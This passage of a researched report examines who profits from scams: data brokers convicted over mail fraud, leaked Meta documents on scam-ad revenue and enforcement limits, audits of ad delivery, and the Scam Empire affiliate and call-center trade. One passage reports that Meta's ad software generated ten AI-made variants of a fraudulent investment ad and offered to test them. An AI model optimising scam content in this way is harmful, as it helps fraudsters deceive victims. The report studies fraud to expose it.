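The agreement did not protect individuals. Steven Fritz Kessler, a former Epsilon vice president, had already pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiracy to commit mail fraud. A grand jury indicted Reger and Lytle in June 2021. Reger had helped set up the unit and later oversaw it as a senior vice president, and Lytle had recruited clients for it.

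Witnesses at Reger and Lytle's two-week trial in May 2024 included victims, Epsilon employees, a list broker and two operators of mail fraud schemes. The jury convicted both men of conspiracy and seven counts of mail fraud. It also convicted Reger of six counts of wire fraud and Lytle of 12. For each man, some counts in the 2022 indictment did not end in conviction. In September 2024, the court sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four.

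Both men appealed. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reports that the federal appeals court heard their case on January 23, 2026, and that the judges questioned the conspiracy case against Lytle. A reversal could change how far criminal liability extends within a sales team, but it would not undo Epsilon's admissions.

### KBM Group and Macromark

KBM Group, another large data firm, also sold to these schemes. Its database covered more than 100 million households, and it had at least 2,500 clients at a time. In the agreement attached to the Department of Justice's *Joint Notice of Agreement and Motion for Deferral of Prosecution* (2021), KBM admitted that between 2012 and 2018 its employees supplied data to more than a dozen clients they knew were committing fraud. The lists covered millions of people. KBM agreed to pay $42 million in penalties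 and compensation, and prosecutors deferred its case for 30 months, as they did Epsilon's.

KBM's emails are very similar to Epsilon's. After seeing a sample sweepstakes letter, the general manager of the unit involved wrote, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." KBM also supplied more than 350,000 names to an astrology business before a court shut it down in November 2014. Given the type of scheme and the date, this may well be the business that Epsilon served. A few months later, KBM signed up another astrology mailer that a broker had described as similar.

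When KBM's finance department checked a new sweepstakes client, it found online complaints calling the client a scam, and the financial controller refused the client credit. The general manager and a vice president persuaded the controller to reverse the decision, and KBM then supplied the client with more than 100,000 names. KBM had no formal policy against supplying deceptive clients, and managers resisted proposals for stricter checks.

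Macromark, a smaller firm that brokered mailing lists, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The plea resulted in a conviction, which Epsilon and KBM could avoid by complying with their agreements.

### Knowledge and intent

Supplying a fraudster does not by itself make a provider guilty of fraud. Prosecutors alleged in the conspiracy count that Reger and Lytle knowingly agreed with others to commit mail and wire fraud, and that the group's members depended on one another's actions. In the other counts, prosecutors alleged that the two men knowingly devised a scheme to get money through false promises that mattered to the people who paid.

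To be guilty, a provider's employee must therefore know about the fraud and intend to take part in it. The jury found that both men knew the data was going to fraudsters, and that Reger intentionally joined the conspiracy with the specific intent to defraud victims. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but carelessness is not enough.

Intent is usually harder to prove than knowledge, because a salesperson can claim to have wanted only the commission. That defense was weak here because the lists could improve results for a fake sweepstakes only by finding more people who would believe it. The employees also kept selling for years after they learned what their clients were doing, and their pay depended partly on those sales.

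A company can be guilty of a crime even if its top managers know nothing about it. Epsilon accepted responsibility for employees who acted within the scope of their jobs and partly for the company's benefit, so a unit that brought in about 1% of its revenue exposed the whole company to prosecution.

These cases prove that providers knowingly helped fraudsters choose victims, but they don't measure how much harm the models added. Some of the victims would probably have received scam letters anyway, since the mailers could get names from other firms. The cases also involve postal fraud from before generative AI, when an employee read the sample letter, took the order and sometimes joked about it by email. An ad platform can approve and deliver an ad without an employee looking at it. Prosecutors would then struggle to find similar emails, which is one reason victims of online scams have turned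 to civil suits.

### What the agreements required

The two agreements impose nearly identical compliance duties. Each company had to:

- adopt a written ban on supplying data for fraudulent or deceptive marketing, and put a senior executive in charge of it
- check clients against public information, including the websites of enforcement agencies
- review the letters and emails that clients planned to send and, where practicable, verify that they matched what clients actually sent
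- keep records of these checks
- train staff, give them a way to report concerns, and discipline those who broke the rules
- investigate companies it planned to buy for the same problem
- let people ask for a copy of their data and tell the company not to sell it, as far as the law required
- review and test the program, and report to the government at least once a year

Most of the clients described above would have failed the first checks. Epsilon's staff had seen the court orders and press releases, and a web search was enough to raise concerns at KBM. Comparing samples with actual mailings takes more work, but it guards against the obvious trick of submitting a harmless letter for approval and mailing a different one.

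The duties also leave the companies a lot of discretion. Many apply only where they are "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate", and neither company had to accept an independent monitor. The government could charge $10,000 a day for failures, or $3.65 million for a full year. The companies' compliance reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many fraudulent clients the new checks stopped or how many honest ones they delayed.

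KBM had also addressed the causes more directly by changing its commission plans to fit the compliance program and removing dropped clients' data from its shared database, with an outside consultant to verify the removal method. Epsilon's list of remedial measures includes no similar data removal, although its employees had kept building models from a client's victim list after a court shut that client down.

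## What leaked documents and audits show about ad delivery

The closest equivalent to Epsilon's emails for a large ad platform is a collection of internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025, in which staff estimated how many scam ads got through and what it would cost to stop them. Horwitz (2025) reported on them for Reuters in a series that began in November 2025. Unlike Epsilon, Meta disputes much of what its documents reportedly show. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

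### Three estimates of scale

The best-known figures come from separate estimates and measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion | Projected income from ads for scams and for banned goods and services, such as illegal gambling and dubious health products |
| 15 billion a day | Times that Meta showed someone a "higher risk" scam ad, meaning one with clear signs of fraud |
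| $7 billion a year | Income from those higher-risk scam ads |

The $16 billion is not all from fraud, since it includes ads for unlicensed casinos, which may pay their winners. The $7 billion leaves out scams disguised well enough to show no clear signs of fraud. The 15 billion counts each time a scam ad is shown, not separate ads or victims, so one person who scrolls past ten scam ads adds ten to the total. Meta's staff also estimated that there were 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid ads, such as fake dating profiles. Controls on advertisers would not stop these attempts.

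Together, the last two rows imply that Meta earned about $1.30 per thousand showings. If one showing in a million produced a victim, the advertiser would have paid about $1,300 per victim. That is far too much for a fake shop that takes $60 per order, but very little for an investment scam, since IC3's complainants lost an average of $118,500 to such scams.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that Meta later found the true number was lower, but he declined to give that number. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta said fraud accounts for less than 10% of its revenue. That could be true even if the leaked estimate was exactly right, because the estimate also covers banned goods.

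The estimate may also miss some fraud, because it covers only ads that break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% violated the letter of its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from scammers posing as big technology companies.

Managers used the 10.1% figure, whatever its flaws, as the baseline for targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. PPC Land puts Meta's 2025 ad revenue at $196.2 billion, up 22% in a year, so 7.3% of it would be about $14.3 billion. If ad revenue kept growing at 22%, 5.8% of it in 2027 would be about $16.9 billion. Meta could therefore meet every target and still earn as much from these ads in 2027 as it did in 2024.

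### Reports and removals

Meta emphasizes other figures. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads by that point in 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a total for all of 2025 of more than 159 million, 92% of which Meta removed before anyone reported them.

Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee quoted by PPC Land, objected that reports can fall because people give up filing them, and that a count of removals means little without the total number of ads. Some evidence supports his first point. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. In a more recent test, of ads rather than messages, European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect ads to Meta, TikTok and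 Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms took down 27%, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

Reports from specialists seem to get better results. If Meta removed 92% of the 159 million ads unprompted, it removed about 13 million after a report. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group with special reporting status under the EU's Digital Services Act. The group estimates that its reports led Meta to remove 5.9 million ads in 2025, which would be nearly half of the 13 million. The two counts may not match, because Debunk.org counted every ad linked to 26,255 pages and Meta may have credited some of those removals to its own systems.

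### How one click leads to more scam ads

Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the company's software personalizes ads to their interests. A click can raise the estimated action rate for similar ads in the ad auction, which raises their total value.

Suppose a scammer bids $40 per sign-up to advertise a fake trading app, and the ad system estimates that a person has a 0.1% chance of signing up. Before accounting for ad quality, the system values the ad at $0.04, so it loses to a shoe shop's ad valued at $0.10. The person then clicks on a similar ad out of curiosity. If the system raises its estimate to 0.4%, the fake app's ad is worth $0.16 and wins at the same bid.

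Other scammers with similar ads benefit from the same click. This resembles Epsilon's pooling of victims' payments, except that nobody has to compile or sell a list. The leaked material doesn't include a figure for how many extra scam ads a click brings. A platform could weaken the effect by identifying scam ads and deleting the clicks on them from the data it uses for predictions, much as KBM removed dropped clients' records from its shared database.

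### The ban threshold and the penalty bid

Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that chance is at least 95%. This threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but an advertiser with a 90% score can still buy ads.

Meta did not always ban advertisers for repeated violations. In a 2024 document, staff wrote that a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. AARP cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report on a document that allowed up to 32 automated strikes for fraud.

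In 2024, Meta introduced penalty bids for advertisers that it suspected of fraud but wouldn't ban. These advertisers have to pay more to win an auction, which cuts their profits and should reduce the number of people who see their ads. Meta is therefore somewhere between a deceived provider and a knowing seller, because it suspects these customers strongly enough to charge them extra but still sells them ads.

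The size of the surcharge is not public, so this example uses invented numbers. Four suspected advertisers each buy a thousand showings for $10, and a 50% surcharge raises each advertiser's price to $15.

| Suspected advertiser | Income per thousand showings, before ad costs | Profit at $10 | Profit at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | $60 | $50 | $45 |
| Fake supplement seller | $20 | $10 | $5 |
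| Fake shop | $13 | $3 | −$2 |
| Honest new shop, wrongly suspected | $12 | $2 | −$3 |

The surcharge drives out both the fake shop and the honest one, but it barely affects the investment scam, which would keep advertising until the price passed $60 per thousand showings. A surcharge therefore works best against fraud with thin margins and can fail to deter the schemes that take the most from each victim. It may still limit their reach, because a scammer with a fixed budget of $3,000 gets 300,000 showings at $10 per thousand but only 200,000 at $15.

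Before the surcharge, the platform earns $40 from these four advertisers. Afterward it earns $30 from the two that stay, plus whatever other advertisers pay for the 2,000 showings given up by the two that left. The platform's total rises to $48 if those showings sell for $9 per thousand, and falls to $38 if they sell for $4.

Stone said that tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. Meta's result was therefore closer to the $38 case, which counts against the idea that penalty bids were mainly a way to profit from scammers. But the higher prices made up for some of the lost revenue, so removing the same advertisers would probably have cost Meta more.

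### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion.

For comparison, staff estimated in November 2024 that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or a public figure. That matches the $7 billion annual rate for higher-risk ads, so the two figures probably overlap and shouldn't be added. If all the lost revenue had come from those ads, the team could have removed less than 4% of them by value. It could have removed many more if Meta counted only the revenue it didn't recover by selling the space to other advertisers.

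The manager in charge wrote that the limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ones blocked by mistake. If a fifth of the blocked revenue came from honest advertisers, the team could block only $108 million in revenue from scams. Better detection would therefore have let the team remove more fraud under the same limit.

Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. In Money.pl's October 2026 interview *Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu* (2026), Meta's Nathaniel Gleicher also denied that the company restricts spending on action against suspect advertisers and argued that fighting scams pays. That view is plausible, because people who have been cheated may stop trusting ads from anyone.

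The leaked material suggests that Meta's leaders gave more weight to short-term costs. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion and wrote that income from the legally risky ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. They also recorded that the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone said this was not company policy. Governments have since gone to court, and *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one such case.

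### Advertisers from China

China blocks Meta's platforms but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these advertisers in 2024. In December 2025, Horwitz and a colleague, Engen Tham, reported that Meta had traced about 19% of this revenue to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, after a change of strategy and, in the words of one document, "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta later disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

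These changes are more informative than the 10.1% estimate, because an overly broad definition of banned ads would probably inflate all three figures. If a quarter of the ads counted as banned had been legitimate each time, the share would still have gone from about 14% to 7% and back to 12%. Meta could evidently halve the share within months. It is less clear how much of the later rise came from disbanding the team, because Meta relaxed other controls at about the same time.

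Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them.

Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, whose ads get special protection. When software flags one, the ad stays up until a human reviews it, which can take days. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than 75% of that spending came from protected accounts. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens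 of accounts.

Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more through penalty bids instead of banning it. Meta said that it later cut ties with the company.

In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, suggested a simpler remedy. A platform could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop agencies whose rate stays above a set limit. This would make the agencies check their own clients, who often have no direct contact with Meta.

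Horwitz also tested the system by placing ads through agencies. In the ads, he asked people whether they would like to earn 10% a week. The ads reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries, which he answered by explaining that he was a reporter. Although the ads broke Meta's rules, its software suggested ten AI-made variants, including one that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system", and offered to test them all for free and move his money to the best performers. He declined. A single trial can't show how often such ads get through.

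### Who sees the ads

The leaked documents are good evidence of what Meta's staff believed and what its managers decided, but outsiders can't check the methods behind their estimates. Independent auditors publish their methods and can often see whom an ad reached, though they usually can't see clicks, Meta's fraud scores or what victims lost.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) recorded the ads that 132 US Facebook users saw on their computers. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022. Annotators classified 32,587 ads by hand and checked advertisers' websites and reviews to identify deceptive ones. Only 1.8% were deceptive, but 36 participants received 80% of the showings of these ads, compared with 60 participants for ordinary ads. This fits the repeat exposure that Meta's staff described,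 although the study did not test whether clicks caused it.

The share of ads classed as "problematic" was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger participants. This category covers deceptive ads, clickbait, potentially prohibited products and sensitive subjects such as loans and gambling. The gap was 7.7 points among ads whose advertisers had kept the default audience of all US adults, so Meta's software was sending more of these ads to older people even though the advertisers hadn't targeted them.

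The result is weaker for scams, because clickbait accounts for 4.1 of the 7.7 points and the 1.1-point age gap for deceptive ads alone was not statistically significant. Hispanic participants, however, saw significantly more deceptive ads with default targeting, by 2.8 points. The panel was small, and the researchers had no data on phones or advertisers' budgets.

Ali and colleagues also found that participants reported disliking 49% of the deceptive ads they rated and 29% of the ordinary ones. Negative feedback therefore adds some information about fraud to the auction's quality score, but participants did not object to about half of the deceptive ads.

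A larger and more recent audit also suggests that scammers let Meta choose much of their audience. In *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, a study for Austria's regulator, Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) searched Meta's public Ad Library and found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads shown between September and November 2025, 71% of them for online gambling. Advertisers left 93% of the ads open to all genders and kept the standard age range for 64%. In Austria, people aged 35 to 54 made up about 45% of the ads' reach, and those aged 18 to 24 less than 9%. Without the same breakdown for ordinary ads, these figures don't show whether the delivery system favored any group.

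The ads had a combined EU reach of about a billion, which counts a person once for each ad they saw. Meta had already removed 62.4% of the ads, and many had run for less than a day. But it had removed only 4.5% of the ads for subscription traps, which hide a recurring charge behind an offer such as an IQ test. These ads reached an average of about 5,800 accounts each, compared with 1,400 for gambling ads. Slow removal probably explains part of that difference, although the two types of ad may also differ in appeal and budget.

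Scam ads can make up a large share of ads but a small share of views. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.57 million English-language ads shown in the EU and UK over 23 days and found that 31% led to scams, phishing or malware. Those ads received only 304 million of 10.76 billion impressions, or under 3%. The average scam ad had about 67 impressions, against roughly 1,000 for the others. Ten advertisers ran 56% of the scam ads, so action against a few accounts could remove many ads, but it would reduce exposure by less. The researchers work for Gen, which sells protection against online threats and so has a commercial interest in the more alarming figure of 31%.

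Some scams do reach mainly older people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined more than 90,000 ads for a report on Medicare scams, according to the Miami Herald. The center found that ads from 30 of the most active scam accounts drew an estimated 215 million views in a year, nearly three-quarters of them from people aged 65 and over, according to the Alliance for Retired Americans' *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads on Facebook* (2026). Medicare mainly serves that age group, so the skew could come from the subject of the ads, the advertisers' targeting or Meta's software. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads, many of which offered fake government benefits and targeted seniors.

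### Gaps in the Ad Library

Audits that rely on the Ad Library can find only the ads Meta makes searchable. In December 2025, Horwitz reported that Meta's staff had identified the search terms Japanese regulators used, run the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Staff wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Stone replied that the deletions were not misleading because they also removed the ads from Meta's platforms.

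Both accounts can be true. The deletions protected some people from real scams, but they also made the regulators' search terms a poor guide to other scam ads. If staff removed 90% of the scam ads that matched those terms, and those ads made up a tenth of the total, a regulator searching for them would find 90% fewer scam ads, although the total had fallen by only 9%.

Auer and colleagues ran into related problems. Some ads they had documented later disappeared from the library. Searches for certain celebrities' names returned nothing, even though the researchers could find relevant ads through the advertisers' accounts. The field for who paid was also unreliable because advertisers can type anything into it, and 11,712 job scam ads listed the payer as "1".

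Their total is therefore more useful as a minimum than as a baseline for measuring progress. A lower count next year could mean either fewer scams or a more thorough cleanup of the search results. A panel like the one Ali and colleagues recruited avoids this problem because it records the ads that appear on people's own screens, even if those ads are later removed from the library.

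## Affiliate networks, lead sales and message testing

Much of the advertising for fake investments comes from affiliates, marketers who earn a fee for each customer they bring to someone else's offer. So the advertiser that an ad platform deals with is often separate from the group that takes the victim's money. The most detailed records of this affiliate trade come from Scam Empire, a leak of 1.9 terabytes of internal files from two call-center operations. An anonymous source gave the files to Swedish Television, which investigated them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists, and other media partners. They published their findings in March 2025.

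According to OCCRP's main story (*Scam empire* on the European Press Prize's website), the larger operation had offices in Israel and several European countries. It took in $240 million from more than 26,000 people between January 2021 and December 2024, or about $9,200 each. The smaller one, in Georgia, took in $35.3 million from 6,179 people between May 2022 and February 2025, or about $5,700 each. These figures come from the operators' accounts. Reporters reached 182 of the people the call centers had targeted, and 166 said they had been scammed.

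### From the ad to the first deposit

In October 2023, Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in northern Sweden, saw a Facebook ad that looked like a news story about a television host's investment success. She entered her contact details, and a marketing firm called Oray Ads passed them to the Georgian call center. An agent persuaded her to deposit about $250, then put her in touch with a "senior financial adviser" who was really a colleague in Georgia. Within five months she had lost her savings and was in debt.

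*THE HUNT*, by Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online abuse, traces the same path through the larger operation's software. The operation listed its offers on GetLinked, a tracking service where affiliates could see which countries and languages an offer covered and what it paid. An affiliate then advertised the offer, usually on social media and often with a fake celebrity endorsement. When someone filled in the form, GetLinked recorded which affiliate and landing page had produced the lead, and sent the person's details to the call center's customer-management software. An agent could call within minutes. After the person's first deposit, finance staff approved the conversion and paid the affiliate.

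The ads did not name the fake brokers. About 40 broker brands got their victims through a smaller number of generic baits with names such as "Quantum AI". A regulator's warning about one broker would therefore do little to help a platform identify which ads to remove.

About 7% of the people who registered made a deposit. For every 1,000 leads, 70 people deposit a total of $17,500, while the affiliate collects about $70,000 at the typical fee of $1,000 per depositor, leaving the operation with a $52,500 loss at that point. It recovers the money because a second team keeps pressing the 70 depositors for more, and at the larger operation's average they would eventually pay about $644,000. Qurium gives a higher expected take of at least $14,000 per victim, but the lower average fits its finding that at least 10% of the money taken went to marketing.

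Paying affiliates by results also shifts the risk of early failure, which Herley described, from the scammer to the affiliate. The affiliate pays for the ads and earns nothing if nobody deposits.

### The price of a victim

Fees varied with how much money the call centers expected to extract. In the records that Qurium (2025) published, an affiliate received $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard. OCCRP found a going rate of about $1,350 for a Swede, the second-highest rate in the world.

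*Partnërka in Crime*, by Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues, provides a much larger set of prices. They collected data from 23 public websites where affiliates search for offers and, after removing reputable brands, counted 449,891 offers from 1,165 affiliate networks between March 2020 and September 2024. Affiliate networks are the intermediaries that recruit affiliates, track sales and pass on the fees.

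| What the person has to do | Median fee to the affiliate |
|---|---|
| Install an app | $0.50 |
| Submit contact details | $2.00 |
| Submit credit card details | $21.20 |
| Make a deposit, in any type of offer | $165.70 |
| Complete an offer with "Bitcoin" in its name, usually by depositing $250 | $582.50 |

The Scam Empire operation paid roughly twice the last figure. This may be because the median also covers poorer countries, or because networks keep some offers off the public sites and reserve them for affiliates with a good record. Cheaper schemes pay far less per deposit. Krebs on Security (2025) describes a fake-gambling program that claims more than 20,000 affiliates and pays them at least $10 per deposit.

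Individual marketers earned large sums. Financial Mirror's *Cyprus call centre served as hub in fraud ring* reports that a call center in the larger operation paid Sierra Media, a Bulgarian firm, €250,000 in the first nine months of 2023, and that another marketer, Cryp, made more than €800,000. A Sierra Media brand received at least €1,000 for the details of a Spanish architect who later lost €400,000. OCCRP's *Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia* (2025) reports that affiliates working with one of the operations earned a total of at least $7.3 million in the first seven months of 2024, down from $10.3 million in the same months of 2023.

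The trade is fairly concentrated. Le Pochat and colleagues found that 47 networks, 4% of the total, listed half of the offers. One of the three largest, Algo Affiliates, is also on Qurium's list of firms that supplied the Scam Empire call centers. Action against a few networks could affect many scams at once, but perhaps not for long, since 639 networks appeared on the listing sites and 544 disappeared during the study. The offers show what merchants were willing to pay, but not how many people fell for each scam.

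### How the call centers sorted their leads

According to Qurium's *THE MILKING*, agents used their first conversation with a new lead partly to assess the person's finances. They asked about age, occupation, salary, investment goals and trading experience, and recorded the answers in the customer-management software. One entry describes a 63-year-old Canadian who owned a company, earned more than 150,000 Canadian dollars a year and wanted to try what he believed was Elon Musk's trading system. An agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old, presumably because she was unlikely to have money. The call centers had no upper age limit and pursued people over 80.

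Agents also screened people by nationality. They avoided anyone from the United States, Israel, Russia or Germany, and asked about second passports to make sure. Qurium thinks the American, Israeli and German exclusions probably reflect the risk of lawsuits. If so, these operators gave up some of the wealthiest victims available to avoid legal risk, which suggests that enforcement could deter this kind of fraud.

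This information resembles the inputs to a response model, but Qurium describes people making the decisions. Staff distributed leads among the agents, reassigned them when an agent made no progress, and checked that agents were not neglecting promising victims. A database called Predator tracked each victim's deposits, last successful call and online status. The operators ranked employees more formally than victims, using leaderboards of the money each agent had taken, and gave bonuses that included luxury watches.

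Victims' data remained useful to fraudsters after the first fraud. The Georgian call center obtained details of people whom other call centers had already defrauded, and its "recovery" staff offered to get their money back for a fee. Epsilon's customers reused victims' data in much the same way, but Qurium found that this last stage brought in little money because the victims had little left and had become suspicious.

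### Traffic distribution and cloaking

Some affiliates also bought visitors from other companies. Qurium names two suppliers, Los Pollos and Taco Loco. Infoblox, a network security company, identifies both as central to VexTrio, its name for a group of advertising businesses with a long history of spam and scams.

These businesses run traffic distribution systems, which decide where to send a person who has clicked on a link. The software can use the visitor's country, device and source to choose the page likely to earn the most. Suppose the choice is between an investment scam that pays $165.70 per deposit and a fake prize draw that pays $2 for contact details. If 0.5% of similar visitors deposit and 20% fill in the form, the investment page earns an average of $0.83 per visitor and the prize draw $0.40. In a country where only 0.1% deposit, the investment page earns $0.17, so the prize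 draw is the more profitable choice. Ad auctions use a similar calculation to choose which ad to show before anyone clicks.

Infoblox's *Inside the Robot* maps VexTrio's infrastructure using records from the domain name system, the internet's address directory. It reports that VexTrio's systems handle billions of transactions a day with little delay. That number measures the systems' capacity rather than the harm they do, because a transaction doesn't necessarily represent a person, let alone a victim. The people behind VexTrio are involved in dozens of small companies around the world. AdsPro, the group that includes Los Pollos, claims a Swiss headquarters but has many employees in Eastern Europe. Not all of its customers sell scams. Qurium traced links spread by a Russian disinformation campaign back to Los Pollos.

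Software that sends different people to different pages can also be used for cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to visitors who appear to be platform reviewers or security researchers and the real page only to likely targets. A platform's approval therefore shows only that one visitor saw an acceptable page at one moment. Qurium found that affiliates in the Scam Empire case used a cloaking service on social media. Epsilon and KBM agreed to compare samples with actual mailings, which can work because a letter is the same for everyone who opens it. The same check may not work for web pages, because they can vary by visitor.

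### Evidence that scammers compare messages

Proof of message testing would have to link different versions of a message to their results and show that someone chose between them on that basis. The GetLinked data come close, because the service logged the landing page behind each lead and the deposits that followed. The operators could have used these logs to work out which pages produced the most victims. But Qurium reports only an overall conversion rate, not a rate for each page, and describes no decision to keep one page and drop another.

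The operation as a whole had enough leads to test which pages produced more depositors. At a 7% conversion rate, 26,000 depositors in four years implies about 370,000 leads, or 7,700 a month. A test needs about 5,500 leads per page to distinguish a page that converts 8% of them from one that converts 7%, with a gap of two standard errors. The whole operation could collect enough for two pages in six weeks. Qurium says that 20 to 25 affiliates did most of the promotion, so a typical one would have needed more than two years. An affiliate could test much faster by counting clicks or completed forms, but would then risk choosing an ad that attracts people who never pay.

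The variety of scam ads is weaker evidence of message testing. The Scam Empire ads used Elon Musk in several countries, the television presenter Ben Fogle in Britain and the host Pablo Motos in Spain, but anyone would vary ads this way to suit local audiences. Removals also create variety, because an affiliate whose ads are taken down needs a steady supply of new ones, whether or not they work better. Fogle said that Facebook took down fake articles about his investment advice after a complaint, but that they soon reappeared. Le Pochat and colleagues found that prize-draw offers for each new iPhone appeared around its release date, which shows that merchants follow the news but not that they run experiments.

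A scammer may not need to design a test, since Meta's software offered to run one on the suspicious ads Horwitz placed.

Most evidence on scripts concerns their content. Gressel and colleagues found that team leads and managers in scam compounds refine the scripts, which their workers follow under strict quotas. Managers may be studying results when they do this, or simply rewriting whatever sounds wrong to them.

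Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, collected 42 scam manuals from public Telegram channels that share material on fraud, mainly in Chinese, and analyzed 26 of them. The list in the study's *Supplementary Material B. Overview of Scam Manuals* includes a 1,926-word process diagram and a 33,263-word guide to inventing a persona, building a relationship and introducing an investment. The researchers matched the manuals' tactics to seven theories from psychology and communication research, including social penetration theory, which holds that people become close by gradually revealing more about themselves.

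The match helps explain why the tactics might work, but it doesn't show that the manuals' writers knew the theories or had measured anything. Experienced fraudsters could arrive at the same methods by imitation and trial and error. Manuals that circulate publicly may also differ from those used by successful operations. Successive editions of one manual, along with the results that prompted each change, would be better evidence.

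Two manuals that Philippine police seized include rules for treating people differently. *A scammer's guide* (McPherson, Huang and Levine, 2025) describes a nine-page Chinese manual that sets out a seven-day plan, sorts women by temperament, upbringing and romantic experience, and recommends a different approach to each type. The other manual, 13 pages long and aimed at men, includes a rule to drop anyone who is still slow to respond at the end of the third day. This rule is a crude response model with one variable, and it makes sense when a worker's time is the main cost.

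The journalists could not establish that anyone had used either manual in a scam, although two former compound workers described similar methods, and one said he had used a comparable document. In a 2024 report they cite, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime noted that police had found such scripts in at least two other raids, in the Philippines and Thailand. This kind of personalization is therefore fairly well documented, but the use of controlled message comparisons is still an inference, though a reasonable one, from the operators' data and incentives.

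### Markets and phone farms that supply scam compounds

A scam compound can buy much of what it needs from service providers, which supply tools, infrastructure and expertise. Le Touz and Wòjcik, writing for Infoblox, call these providers one of the key drivers of romance-baiting scams.

The best-known market for these services was Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace owned by the Cambodian financial conglomerate Huione Group. Independent vendors sold money laundering services, personal data, social media accounts and software for fake investment sites, and the marketplace held the buyer's payment until the vendor delivered. In April 2025, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the marketplace's membership at more than 970,000 and estimated that it had received at least $24 billion in cryptocurrency over four years. Laundering accounted for much of that business, so the total is a poor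 measure of what scammers spend on data and marketing.

In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit named Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern" and alleged that it had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. A final rule in October barred US banks from handling accounts for it. Telegram had closed the marketplace's channels in May. This removed a trusted intermediary, but the vendors and their customers remained, and the vendors moved to competing markets.

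US prosecutors describe a more self-sufficient operation. An indictment unsealed in October 2025 charges Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering through compounds that used forced labor. Prosecutors allege that his records described phone farms, banks of phones that run many accounts at once. At two sites, 1,250 phones allegedly controlled 76,000 accounts on one social media platform, or about 60 per phone. A group with that many accounts can contact strangers without buying ads. Advertiser verification therefore wouldn't affect it, but limits on bulk registration might.

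According to prosecutors, Prince Group documents also advised against profile photos of women who were "too beautiful", because such photos made accounts look fake. This advice seems to come from experience, but as with the manuals, the documents don't include results to support it. Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of bitcoin that was worth about $15 billion when they announced the case. Prince Group has denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, not the United States, so an American jury may never hear the evidence.

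### What the advertising firms knew

The organizations that studied the Scam Empire files disagree about whether the marketers knew they were serving scammers. In its main story, OCCRP found no evidence that the firms knew, though it lists unlicensed platforms, regulators' warnings, fake endorsements and unusually high fees as warning signs. Qurium argues that affiliates were aware of the fraud, citing the fake celebrities, the cloaking and the payments in cryptocurrency.

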